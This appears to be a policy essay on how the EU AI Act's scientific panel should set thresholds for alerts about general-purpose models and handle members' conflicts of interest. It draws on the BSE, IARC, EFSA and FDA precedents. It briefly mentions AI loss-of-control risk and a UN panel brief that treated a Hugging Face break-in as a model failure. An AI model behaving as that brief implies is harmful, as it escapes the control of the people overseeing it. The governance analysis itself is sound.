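In the formula, "remote" was an estimate of p, and the caveat described C_m. Anyone who repeated only the estimate left out the caveat, which could justify acting on a small probability. If a miss had been 100 times as bad as a needless precaution, the threshold would have been about 1%, so a 3% chance of human infection would have been enough to justify acting.

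"No evidence" was also little reassurance in 1989, because diseases of this kind can take many years to produce symptoms. Doctors would have seen almost no human cases by then even if people were catching BSE.

The government took precautions. It banned the suspect cattle feed in July 1988, before the working party made any recommendation, and it ordered the slaughter of cattle suspected of having the disease. In November 1989 it banned the riskiest offal from all human food, which went beyond the working party's advice on baby food. Its worst failure was in what it told people. It could have acted on the same evidence while being frank about the doubt. The UN panel did better in September 2026, when it refused to treat uncertainty about loss of control as reassurance. A panel can protect its caveat by putting it in the same sentence as the probability, so that anyone who quotes only one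 must visibly cut the sentence.

### A false alarm: Spanish cucumbers

On 26 May 2011, during an outbreak of a rare strain of E. coli in northern Germany, Hamburg's health minister announced that laboratory staff had found the bacteria on cucumbers from Spain. Shops across Europe stopped selling them. Five days later, further tests showed the strain on the cucumbers was not the one making people ill. In June investigators traced the outbreak to sprouts from a farm in Lower Saxony, and later to fenugreek seeds from Egypt. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, counted 53 deaths.

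Spanish growers estimated their losses at around €200 million a week. The EU set aside more than €200 million to compensate vegetable growers in many member states, including some whose crops nobody had named. Russia banned vegetables from the whole EU in early June, after the correction.

Hamburg's officials had some reason to act early. The cucumbers did carry harmful bacteria, patients were dying, and another week of silence about the true source would have cost lives. A low threshold was right for taking the suspect batches off sale while the laboratory finished identifying the strain, but publicly naming a whole country's crop as a source of the outbreak required a higher one. Such mistakes can also lead to a miss, since shoppers told to avoid cucumbers may feel safe eating sprouts.

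An AI panel could repeat the error by naming a model as the cause of an attack when it had shown only that the model was capable of one. Showing that the model caused the attack takes more evidence.

### Verdicts that IARC revised

IARC put coffee in Group 2B in 1991 because some studies linked it with bladder cancer. In 2016 a new working group reviewed more than 1,000 studies and moved it to Group 3, "not classifiable". Coffee drinkers were also more likely to smoke, and later research better separated the effects of the two habits. Saccharin, a sweetener, was in Group 2B for about 12 years because it caused bladder tumours in rats. IARC moved it to Group 3 in 1999, after researchers showed the tumours came from a process in rat urine that does not occur in people.

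Revisions can also raise a rating. An IARC working group classified diesel exhaust as "probably carcinogenic" in 1988, and another moved it up to Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", in 2012, after large studies of exposed workers.

IARC deserves credit for these changes, since any panel will sometimes be wrong and should correct itself. The label on coffee said only "possibly", which left room for the later result, so it would be unfair to call it a plain false alarm. But coffee kept the label for 25 years. IARC's labels have no expiry date, and each stands until the agency reviews the substance again. An AI panel that worked this way could leave a warning in force long after the provider had withdrawn the model.

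### What "reason to suspect" requires

Article 90 doesn't define "reason to suspect", and the EU panel has yet to report an alert that would show how it interprets the phrase. The surrounding text suggests a low threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, a copy of another of the Act's introductory paragraphs, states that alerts are meant to make the AI Office aware of models that "should possibly be classified" as carrying systemic risk, which is a weaker standard than "probably". The contrast with "serious and substantiated concern" and the panel's limited access to evidence also support a low threshold. An inquiry would have little left to do if the panel had to prove its case first.

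An alert needs facts and reasons, which raises the bar, so a general fear of large models isn't enough. The risk must also be "concrete" and "identifiable", but those words describe the risk, not the strength of the proof. The panel can therefore alert on a suspicion, provided it says exactly what it suspects.

A reasonable reading is that the panel may alert when specific facts about a model make the danger likely enough to justify the cost of an inquiry. With the costs used above, that could mean a probability of a few per cent. On the classification ground, the panel can often check the facts more directly, for example by estimating how much computation went into training, so it may reach a higher probability with little extra work. But it shouldn't wait for a higher probability if the provider holds the missing figures and only the AI Office can demand them.

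Lawyers for a provider would probably argue for a threshold closer to "more likely than not", because an alert can damage a company's reputation. With a 50% threshold, the panel would be treating a needless inquiry as just as bad as a missed danger, which is hard to justify for a procedure meant to trigger investigations.

### Grades and expiry dates

The panel could use two grades of alert, because a request for documents should look different from a call to withdraw a model. It would issue an inquiry alert when the evidence justifies asking questions or running tests, perhaps at a 2% probability that the model is dangerous. It would issue an urgent alert when the evidence already supports considering a restriction while the evaluation continues, perhaps at 33%.

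Every alert would also lapse on a set date unless the panel renewed it. For an alert about a concrete risk, 60 days seems reasonable, with an earlier review if the provider changes the model or its safeguards. An alert about classification could last six months, because a model's abilities change more slowly than its filters. When an alert lapses, the panel should publish the reason, so that the provider can't present the lapse as evidence that the model is safe.

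Neither Article 90 nor the EU panel's rules mention grades or expiry dates, but both could be added. The regulation lets the panel adopt "more specific procedures" for alerts and requires the AI Office's system to allow alerts to be changed, withdrawn and closed. The panel can't adopt those procedures alone, because the secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, has to propose and agree to them.

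The case against grades is serious. The law gives every qualified alert the same effect, but the AI Office might use a low grade as an excuse to close the file. Members who disagree could settle on the lower grade to avoid an argument, and providers could bargain over the grade. The philosopher Katie Steele has argued that scientists who must fit their beliefs into a few official categories make a value judgement in deciding which way to round. So grades don't remove Rudner's problem, and having two grades creates two thresholds to dispute. The public may also ignore the definitions, as it did with "possibly carcinogenic".

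The United States has tried several systems for terrorism warnings. The first, introduced in 2002, had five colours. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour, so the lower two were useless and yellow came to mean little. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colours with two grades of alert, each with an end date. It then issued no alerts for more than four years because nothing had met the threshold, and in December 2015 it added a lower grade called a bulletin. Officials then issued one bulletin after another for years.

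That history supports having few alert levels and a low threshold for the first, but it also shows how easily renewal becomes a habit. The panel should therefore have to vote again to extend an alert, citing evidence gathered since the last vote. A provider could then cause an alert to lapse by withholding the documents the panel needs to renew it. To prevent this, a provider's failure to answer the AI Office's questions should count as a reason to extend an inquiry alert, though not to raise it to an urgent one.

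## Deciding who may vote: conflicts of interest

Article 90 lets the EU panel issue an alert based on a suspicion, so its members will sometimes ask outsiders to trust their judgement before anyone has proof. A provider that can't yet disprove an alert can still question the motives of the people who voted for it. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, says in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine even a fully competent panel's reports.

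A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway a member's judgement, or reasonably appear to. A member can have a conflict and still vote honestly. Not every tie is a conflict. A retired professor's old grant from a carmaker, for example, probably wouldn't affect their judgement of whether a chatbot helps people make weapons. Members list their ties in a declaration of interests, and someone else then has to decide which ones matter.

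### Exclude, manage or disclose

A panel can exclude anyone who has a specified kind of conflict of interest. This rule is easy to state and check, and it leaves few conflicts for critics to find. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, urged the European Commission to adopt it in a letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). The letter quotes David Michaels, a former head of the American workplace safety agency, who wrote that conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly, and that the EU already paid enough good researchers to fill a panel without industry-funded experts.

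The main drawback of excluding experts with conflicts of interest is lost expertise, and ICCL's own evidence suggests the loss could be large. Its letter quotes Jonathan Kanter, then the top American antitrust official, who said that in many fields it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". If he was right, a strict rule might leave a panel short of people who understand how companies build the largest models.

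A panel can instead manage conflicts by admitting experts with ties and keeping them away from the tasks those ties affect. This lets the panel draw on more expertise. But it relies on officials to judge which ties affect which tasks, and a member who leaves before the vote may already have influenced weeks of discussion.

The least restrictive policy is to disclose members' conflicts of interest and let readers judge. This excludes no one from the panel, but disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Scientists who face their peers may behave better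 than the advisers in this experiment, but the result is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

Most panels combine these policies. The *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee with no direct ties to industry or government, but allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. Disclosure practices also vary, as *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) shows by comparing three bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's disclosure form in a searchable database, and the WHO discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them.

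### EFSA and its critics

EFSA mostly managed conflicts of interest in its first decade, and critics then pushed it towards excluding people who had them. In May 2012 the chair of its Management Board, Diána Bánáti, resigned to take a senior post at the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute, a research body that food and chemical companies fund. The European Parliament delayed approving EFSA's accounts the same month. In October the European Court of Auditors reported on conflicts of interest at four agencies, including EFSA and EMA. It found that EFSA and EMA had more developed policies than the other two, but none of the four managed conflicts adequately.

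Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, made its own counts using the experts' published declarations. *Unhappy Meal* (2013) reported that more than half of the 209 scientists on EFSA's panels had direct or indirect ties to the industries whose products they assessed. *Recruitment Errors* (2017) put the share with financial conflicts at 46%.

EFSA objected that the group had treated interests as conflicts. EFSA compares each tie with the panel's work, so advising a packaging company might disqualify someone from the panel on packaging but not from the one on animal health. The campaigners counted ties to the wider food industry because a company with a stake in one decision often has a stake in others. Each count can be right by its own definition, and neither shows whether the ties changed any opinion. But it is easy to write a headline saying that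 half the experts have conflicts, and an agency needs several sentences to answer it.

In June 2017 EFSA adopted a stricter independence policy, with a two-year cooling-off period for scientists who had worked for industry, or advised it, on matters within a panel's remit. Experts could not hold shares in companies that the panel's work affected, and private money could make up no more than 25% of the research budget they managed. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the cooling-off period did not cover research funding or any work outside the panel's remit.

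The 25% ceiling is arbitrary, since nobody can show that a scientist becomes less reliable between 24% and 26%, but an outsider can check it. EFSA's reliance on remits would work badly for AI. EFSA can sort ties among ten specialised panels, but the EU panel covers all general-purpose models, so almost any tie to an AI company falls within its remit.

### Do interests change votes?

The best evidence comes from the United States, where committees of outside experts vote in public on questions about new medicines before the FDA decides. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared how members with different financial ties voted, using a statistical model to adjust for other differences. It covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

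The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. A tie with an odds ratio of 1.49 is associated with odds 1.49 times as high, so a 50% chance becomes 1.49/2.49, or about 60%. The last column gives the resulting chance for a member who would otherwise be equally likely to vote either way.

| Member's tie | Odds ratio, compared with no ties | Chance of voting for the company |
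|---|---|---|
| Only to the company seeking approval | 1.49 | 60% |
| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for that company only | 4.97 | 83% |

The middle result could easily be chance. Members with ties to several competing companies voted much like members with none, perhaps because their interests offset one another or because companies all seek out the most respected experts. Treating every tie alike would exclude some people who showed no measurable bias, and would overlook the main warning in the data, that a close tie to one company is worse than looser ties to several.

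The study can't prove that the ties caused the votes. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its medicine, in which case they would have voted the same way without the seat. The FDA had also removed some people with serious conflicts before the votes, so the data don't include them. The findings may not fully apply to an alert panel, which decides whether to warn about a product, because medicines committees mostly decide whether to approve one.

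Biased votes don't always change the outcome. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 FDA drug committee meetings and recalculated the votes without members who had declared conflicts. The margins usually became less favourable to the drug, but the majority decision never changed.

The same is likely on a panel of 60. Suppose six members each have a tie to one provider, and the tie raises their chance of voting against an alert from 50% to 60%. The alert would lose 0.6 of a vote on average. If their ties were as strong as an advisory board seat, it would lose about two votes. Either loss could decide a close case, but a rapporteur with the same tie could do more harm by drafting a weak alert for the other 59 members to read.

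### One expert and an annulled decision: D&A Pharma

EU courts don't require proof that a conflict of interest changed a decision before they annul it. D&A Pharma, a French company, wanted to sell Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence. When it challenged the European Medicines Agency's first negative opinion, the agency's medicines committee consulted a group of outside experts, one of whom had also been working on a rival product. The committee again advised against approval, and the Commission refused authorisation in July 2020. The company lost its first court case in 2022, but on 14 March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set aside that judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal (case C-291/22 P).

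EU law divides impartiality into two parts. Subjective impartiality means that nobody involved shows bias or personal prejudice. Objective impartiality means that the procedure offers enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about possible bias. To succeed on the second part, a company only has to raise a legitimate doubt that the authority can't dispel, not show that an expert was biased. The expert in this case was one member of a group that only advised a committee, which in turn advised the Commission, but the conflict still counted against the final decision.

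The annulment required the Commission to reconsider the application almost four years after refusing it, but it didn't establish that the medicine worked.

ICCL cited the case to warn the Commission that AI providers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial. A provider probably couldn't challenge a qualified alert, because an alert is only a request for the AI Office to look into something. It would wait for a restriction or a fine and then argue that a conflicted panel member had tainted the process. The Commission could reply that it had made its own evaluation between the alert and the decision. That defence would be stronger than the one it had over Hopveus, but it might still fail.

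The court annulled the decision in D&A Pharma because the expert had a tie to a rival. A panel that checks only for ties to the provider under review would miss this kind of conflict. The leading AI providers compete directly with one another, so a member who owns shares in one may gain from an alert about another.

### What Article 10 bars

The draft rules for the EU panel stated that experts should not have "financial or other interests" in a provider, according to ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). Article 10 of the final regulation, which the European Commission adopted in March 2025, is narrower. It says that experts must not be employed by a provider or have a contractual relationship with one during their term of office, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

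It is unclear whether that last phrase qualifies only the contract or the job as well. Applying it to jobs too would avoid removing people whom nobody meant to exclude, since most of the panel's members work in academia. The Act's definition of a provider includes bodies that give their models away, so a university that releases a model under its own name can be a provider, and its professors are then a provider's employees. The argument for applying the phrase only to contracts is that a job with a provider would almost certainly affect someone's independence.

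The qualifier is also needed for contracts, because anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) left the qualifier out and barred any employment or contractual relationship at the time of application and throughout the term. Read literally, this rule would disqualify most people who know how the products work.

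The table applies the draft, the final article and the declaration form to four common ties.

| Tie | Draft rule | Final Article 10(2) | Declaration form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a provider | Barred | Not barred | Declare if worth over €10,000, or 5% or more of the votes, in one company |
| Research grant from a provider | Probably barred | Barred if the expert has a contract that could affect independence | Declare for the past five years |
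| Spouse's job at a provider | Unclear | Not barred | Declare |
| Past job at a provider | Probably not barred | Not barred | Declare for the past five years |

The final text weakened the rule most on shares. The form's threshold applies to each company separately, so an expert could hold €9,000 in each of four providers, or €36,000 in all, and truthfully answer "no" to the question about investments. The expert might still disclose these shares in response to a broad question at the end of the form about anything else that could seem to undermine independence.

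A professor who signs a grant agreement with the provider has a contract with it, but a professor whose university signs instead does not, even though the same money pays for the same laboratory. The declaration form handles this better than the article does because it covers support to the expert's research organisation as well as to the expert. It also covers non-monetary support, which would seem to include free computing time or special access to a model.

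Article 10 requires only that experts declare a spouse's job. The form defines close family as a spouse or registered partner, children and parents. This excludes an unmarried, unregistered partner of twenty years and a sister who runs a provider's safety team. Either relationship could raise the kind of legitimate doubt that mattered in D&A Pharma.

The article is weakest on past jobs, because its ban runs only "throughout the term of office". The call extended the ban back to the date of application. Applications closed on 14 September 2025 and the Commission announced the panel on 1 June 2026, so someone who left a provider the day before applying could have joined the panel less than nine months later. EFSA's 2017 policy would have required a two-year gap. The regulation also doesn't stop a member from joining a provider the day after leaving the panel, and a member who hopes to do so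 may be thinking about it when an alert comes up.

A court might read the rule more strictly. The AI Act requires "independence from any provider", and the Commission can't use an implementing regulation to narrow the Act. A provider under investigation could argue that a member with a large holding in its main rival was never independent, even if the member complied with Article 10.

The Commission assesses ties that the article doesn't bar. Under its guidance, a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict, which was also EFSA's defence. If officials find a conflict, they can refuse the appointment or restrict the member's role, for example by keeping the member out of drafting, discussions or votes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office must have procedures to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts. The Commission publishes the members' declarations with their biographies.

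This mix is reasonable, but the Commission should have kept the ban on shares. Experts can sell shares, but they can't undo a past job and shouldn't have to choose between the panel and a spouse's career. An exception for broad investment funds would keep the burden small. A two-year cooling-off period after jobs at providers would do more harm to the panel, because experts' knowledge of the largest models would be out of date by the time they could join.

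### What ICCL asked for and what it got

In its November 2024 submission, ICCL praised the draft's emphasis on avoiding conflicts of interest and asked for several changes. The final regulation includes one of them in full.

ICCL wanted a deadline for the AI Office to process the panel's requests. The final text sets a two-week deadline for both requests for information and qualified alerts. The two weeks start only when the Office has a complete file, and the Office can ask for more information before it decides, so the process could take much longer.

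ICCL also wanted any declared conflict to make an applicant ineligible, but the Commission did not adopt this. It also dropped "absence of conflict of interest" from the selection criteria, though it kept impartiality, objectivity and independence from any provider. ICCL had objected to a recital directing officials to consider "possible conflicts" when assigning tasks, reasoning that a panel without conflicts would have none to consider. The Commission kept the recital and repeated the idea in Article 7 of the final text. ICCL's reasoning was weaker here, because a member with no ties to any provider may still have designed the test on which an alert depends, and should not lead the review of that test.

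Two of ICCL's proposals on openness also failed. ICCL asked the AI Office to publish its decisions on the panel's requests, with reasons. Instead, the Office must notify the panel when it refuses a request for information, and it reports regularly to the AI Board, which represents the member states. ICCL also wanted the regulation's references to trade secrets removed because panel members already have a legal duty of secrecy, but the references stayed.

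### The UN panel's donors and declarations

The UN panel started with fewer rules. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the resolution creating the panel set no process for adopting rules on conflicts. He notes that the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs had to write the rules themselves. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* excluded UN employees and allowed no more than two members from any one organisation, which limits a single company to 5% of the seats.

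Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel a week after its first report came out in July 2026. The report named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It didn't give the amounts or any conditions, or include declarations by individual members. The critics stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They asked for published declarations, details of all funding, and a standing committee with the power to make members step aside. They also wanted donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody could link one government's money to a particular result.

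Their article ended with its own disclosures. Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote it, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published it, had received grants from the Omidyar Network. Neither fact refutes the argument, but a few lines of disclosure let readers take both into account.

The dispute grew in September, days after the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, a Byline Times investigation (Ahmed, 2026), reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The case shows why a panel should publish its ties before a journalist finds them. An acknowledged conflict doesn't show that a donor influenced the brief, which was unflattering to OpenAI.

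The UN's standing defence of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, given in the panel's published answers, is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a newsletter essay on the governance of expert roles, gives the UN more credit than its critics do. According to the essay, the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including that a member would step aside from certain work.

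If so, the UN panel does manage conflicts, and its main failing is that outsiders can't check how well. This is serious because the panel has no legal powers and depends entirely on being believed. It could publish a one-page summary for each member, listing their ties and the safeguards agreed, without reopening any appointments.

### One expert on several bodies

Kahl's main subject is Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Bengio also chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, and chairs a group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. In July 2025 he joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund later awarded up to £697,756 to a project he leads at LawZero, the non-profit he founded.

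When a member of the House of Lords asked about this, the government answered that the advisory board has no role in choosing which projects to fund, and that the grant went to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. It didn't answer the part about declarations and recusals. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio. Each body may have checked its own appointment properly without anyone examining how the roles affect one another.

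A scientist who sits on both the UN and EU panels can also end up reviewing their own work. Both panels have taken up loss of control, and a shared member would find it harder than the others to tell the EU panel that the UN panel's brief was wrong. This conflict isn't financial, and the shared member may be the best-informed person on the panel. The sensible response is to let that member explain the earlier work and answer questions, but to appoint someone else as rapporteur.

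Each panel could ask members to declare their seats on other bodies and any conclusions they have already signed about the model or incident under review. The EU form covers posts, advisory boards and past expert opinions, so it should already contain most of this information, though someone would still need to check it again whenever a new task begins. Banning overlapping memberships would be excessive, since it would deprive smaller or newer panels of the most experienced people.

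### Funders, governments and opinions

The panel should apply the same test to all of a member's ties, although disputes about conflicts tend to focus on companies. It should ask whether this particular alert could change something the member has or depends on, such as money, a job or a reputation. If so, the panel should consider how large and recent the stake is and whether it favours one side.

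Suppose a foundation provides 60% of a research institute's budget, and the foundation's founder owns a large stake in a provider. The institute's director has good reason to worry about an alert on that provider, even with no direct tie to the company. If the foundation instead campaigns for strict AI laws, the director may have reason to welcome an alert. EFSA's 25% ceiling on private research money could apply to both cases. The European Commission's form already has a question about support from non-profit and governmental bodies, but Article 10 bars only ties to providers.

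Governments can have stakes too. Digital Watch reported that Ukraine, which had complained about Russia's nominee, abstained when the General Assembly appointed the UN panel by 117 votes to two. A nomination alone is weak evidence of dependence, because many governments nominate respected scientists and then have no further contact with them. A salary from a ministry that has subsidised a national AI company is much stronger evidence. On the EU panel, the Commission pays rapporteurs for tasks that the AI Office requests but has no similar arrangement for alerts that members start themselves. The sums are probably small, but they give members an incentive to put the Office's requests ahead of their own alerts.

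Strong opinions are the hardest case. Applicants must state on the EU form whether they have held a position in which they "defended an opinion" in the field, and almost any active researcher could answer yes. A general belief that advanced AI is dangerous, or that the danger is exaggerated, shouldn't disqualify anyone, because excluding everyone with such a belief would leave only people who had never thought about the subject. But a member who has publicly called for the withdrawal of the model under review would lose face by voting against an alert, as would a member who has publicly declared it safe by voting for one. Both should give evidence but not vote.

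Recusal can't correct a leaning that much of the panel shares. Tucker and colleagues observed that the UN report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. In October 2026, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson asked in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* why the panel had chosen the Hugging Face break-in for its first brief and treated it mainly as a failure of the model rather than a question of the company's conduct. Their own view is just as contestable, but the question is fair. A panel can address it by appointing people who disagree about what matters most and by publishing how it picks its topics.

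### When members step aside

Recusals make it harder for the EU panel to issue a qualified alert. Article 18 requires a simple majority of the panel's members, which means 31 of 60. It makes no adjustment for members who can't take part, so a recusal has the same effect as a no vote. If ten members recuse themselves, the alert needs 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%. If twenty do, it needs 31 of 40, or 78%.

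The panel would therefore find it harder to issue an alert about a provider with ties to many members than about one with ties to none. Even if every member acted properly, the rule would give the most protection to the companies that had funded the most research. Requests for documents have the same problem, because they need the support of a third of all members.

The Commission could fix this by requiring a majority of the members eligible to vote, with a minimum of perhaps 20 votes in favour so that a small group couldn't speak for the whole panel. The panel probably can't make this change itself, because its own rules can add to the procedure in Article 18 but can't lower the required majority. Until the regulation changes, the Commission has a practical reason to be stricter when it appoints members, because it can fill a seat with someone from the reserve list who has no ties but can't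 replace a vote that a sitting member has to give up.

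## Bringing in industry expertise

Conflict-of-interest rules often bar the people who know a product best from voting on it, because they work for its maker. A provider's engineers know which data went into a model, which safeguards failed in early tests, and other details that nobody documented. Outsiders can learn much of this from documents, but only if they know what to ask for.

The problem is worse for AI than for food or pesticides because so much of the leading work happens inside companies. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90% of 2024's notable models to industry. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies have competed harder for researchers since then, so the share is probably no lower today.

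Appointing academics only partly avoids the problem. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. These departments are unusually close to those companies, so the share may be lower among the academics on the EU panel.

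### IARC's five roles

IARC deals with this by giving everyone at a Monographs meeting one of five roles, which its preamble defines.

| Role | Who fills it | Drafts text | Speaks | Decides the classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group member | A scientist without a conflict of interest, serving in a personal capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited specialist | A scientist with critical knowledge and a conflict of interest | Only text that doesn't describe or interpret cancer data | Yes | No |
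| Representative | Someone from a national or international health agency | No | Not barred | No |
| Observer | A scientist, often sent by a company or campaign group | No | Only if a chair allows it | No |
| Secretariat | IARC's own scientists | If a chair asks | Yes | No |

IARC's invited specialist role is meant for people with industry knowledge. A company chemist could explain how workers come into contact with a solvent, and even draft that passage, but wouldn't be allowed to write the paragraph on whether the solvent gave them cancer. IARC invites specialists only when it needs them, and in small numbers.

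Observers have much less influence. IARC tells them to watch the meeting and not to try to sway it, and chairs usually let them speak only after the members have discussed a point. Observers may not contact members beforehand or lobby them at any time. IARC tries to balance observers from groups with different views, so a manufacturer's scientist may attend alongside one from a campaign group.

These rules control who writes and who decides, but a specialist who spends a week in discussion with the working group may still change several members' minds without drafting any text on cancer. IARC accepts that risk because members can question and contradict the specialist, and because readers can see who took part. It publishes the participants' names and main affiliations about two months before each meeting.

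### Why IARC tightened the roles

In 2002, two former insiders accused IARC of allowing industry too much influence. Lorenzo Tomatis, who had launched the Monographs and directed the agency from 1982 to 1993, argued that the programme had become less protective of public health. James Huff, who had led the programme in the late 1970s, argued in the same journal that industry's influence had contributed to a series of lowered classifications.

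One disputed case was DEHP, a chemical that softens plastics. In 2000 an IARC working group moved it from Group 2B to Group 3, reasoning that the way it caused liver tumours in rodents did not apply to people. Another group moved it back to 2B in 2011, after newer studies had weakened that reasoning. The reversal is consistent with Huff's complaint, but also with an honest mistake by the first group. IARC lowered saccharin's classification for a similar reason, and that decision has stood.

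IARC's leaders rejected the accusation, but the agency changed its practice. Under Vincent Cogliano, who took over the Monographs in 2003, it began to keep experts with conflicts of interest out of the working group, and a new preamble set out the five roles in 2006. This was a sensible response. Nobody could prove or disprove a charge about what members had been thinking in 2000, but IARC could reduce the ties that future critics could point to.

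### Christopher Portier and glyphosate

The most bitter dispute over an invited specialist concerned Christopher Portier, an American biostatistician with ties to campaigners and, later, to lawyers. Portier had run a federal agency on toxic substances, and in 2014 he chaired the advisory group that recommended that IARC review glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. When the working group met in March 2015, he was working part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. IARC therefore made him an invited specialist, and he had no vote when the group placed glyphosate in Group 2A.

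Later that month, after IARC announced the result, Portier agreed to advise an American law firm that went on to represent people suing Monsanto, the maker of the best-known glyphosate weedkiller. In 2017 he testified that he had earned about $160,000 from this work. He also campaigned in Europe against EFSA's more favourable view of glyphosate. Monsanto and its supporters argued that his role had tainted the classification.

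Portier replied that he had no agreement with any law firm about glyphosate at the time of the meeting. IARC pointed out that he had neither drafted the text on cancer nor taken part in the evaluation, which 17 other scientists had carried out. Tom Sorahan, an epidemiologist who attended as Monsanto's observer, told the company afterwards that the meeting had followed IARC's guidelines.

IARC has the stronger argument about the vote. Under its rules, it had identified Portier's possible conflict of interest and limited what he could do, and a hostile witness thought the meeting had followed those rules. But they covered only the meeting. Portier had helped put glyphosate on the agenda a year before it, and nothing stopped him from taking paid work on the same product a few weeks after it. An AI panel could ask everyone who attends, with or without a vote, to declare any paid work on the models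 they discussed for two years afterward. A ban would be stronger, but specialists whom the panel pays little or nothing might then refuse to come.

### EFSA's hearing experts

EFSA gives experts with conflicts of interest a narrower role. A panel can invite a "hearing expert", who may work for industry, to share what they know on a particular point. The expert can't draft the panel's opinion or help adopt it.

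An EFSA hearing expert, who only answers questions about one item, has less chance to sway a panel than an IARC specialist, who can join the discussion all week. But the panel also learns less from the hearing expert. Engineers often help most by noticing that everyone else has misunderstood something, which is hard to do when they can only answer questions. EFSA's approach suits subjects with standard tests, where the panel knows what information it needs. Methods for testing AI models are still changing, so a panel will often need an expert who can speak up without being asked.

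### Should industry members have a vote?

The UN panel gives company employees full membership. One argument for this is that a provider would find it hard to dismiss an alert that people from its own industry had voted for. Support from someone with a reason to oppose an alert is strong evidence that it is justified. Suppose the panel considers alerts on 1,000 models, 20 of which are dangerous, and an employee of the provider would support 60% of justified alerts but only 5% of unjustified ones. The employee would support alerts on 12 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so an alert with that support would have about a 20% chance of being justified, compared with 2% before the employee's vote was known. If the employee didn't support the alert, the chance would fall only to about 0.9%.

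But the panel can get this evidence without giving the employee a vote, because readers would learn just as much from a signed comment supporting the alert. A vote would add only the power to help block the alert, and on the EU panel ten no votes from industry members would have the same effect as ten recusals.

Supporters of industry votes can also point out that company researchers don't all think alike. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of companies building the most advanced models, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed a letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow automated AI development. These people would not necessarily protect their employers at any cost, but asking for a rule that binds every company is much easier than voting for an alert about a product that pays one's salary.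 The American medicines committees, where members with a tie to a single company tended to favour it, are a closer comparison to such a vote.

Trade secrets are another obstacle. Voting members need to see the evidence, which may include training methods that a provider hides from its rivals. If a rival's employee had a vote, the provider would have good reason to withhold documents and an obvious complaint to raise in court afterwards.

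Panel members without industry ties may have a bias of their own, such as a professional interest in finding danger. This is the best remaining argument for giving industry members a vote, but their votes would only add a second bias. The FDA has long compromised by letting an industry representative join a committee's discussions without voting. In April 2025, it announced that it would limit even this by keeping employees of the companies it regulates off its committees wherever the law allowed.

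The case against letting industry members vote is stronger for alerts about named products than for general reports like the UN panel's, which single out fewer companies and depend more on a broad range of views. But the UN panel's first brief was about an incident at one company, OpenAI, and the panel's members from rival companies should comment on briefs like that without voting.

### The EU's forum and its hearings

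The EU puts companies in a separate body, the Advisory Forum. GRIP's *EU appoints members to AI Act scientific and advisory groups* reports that the Forum has 174 members, nearly three times as many as the panel. The Forum met for the second time on 16 November 2026. One co-chair, Catarina Nunes Santos, is an executive at Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells prediction software. The other, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, works for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

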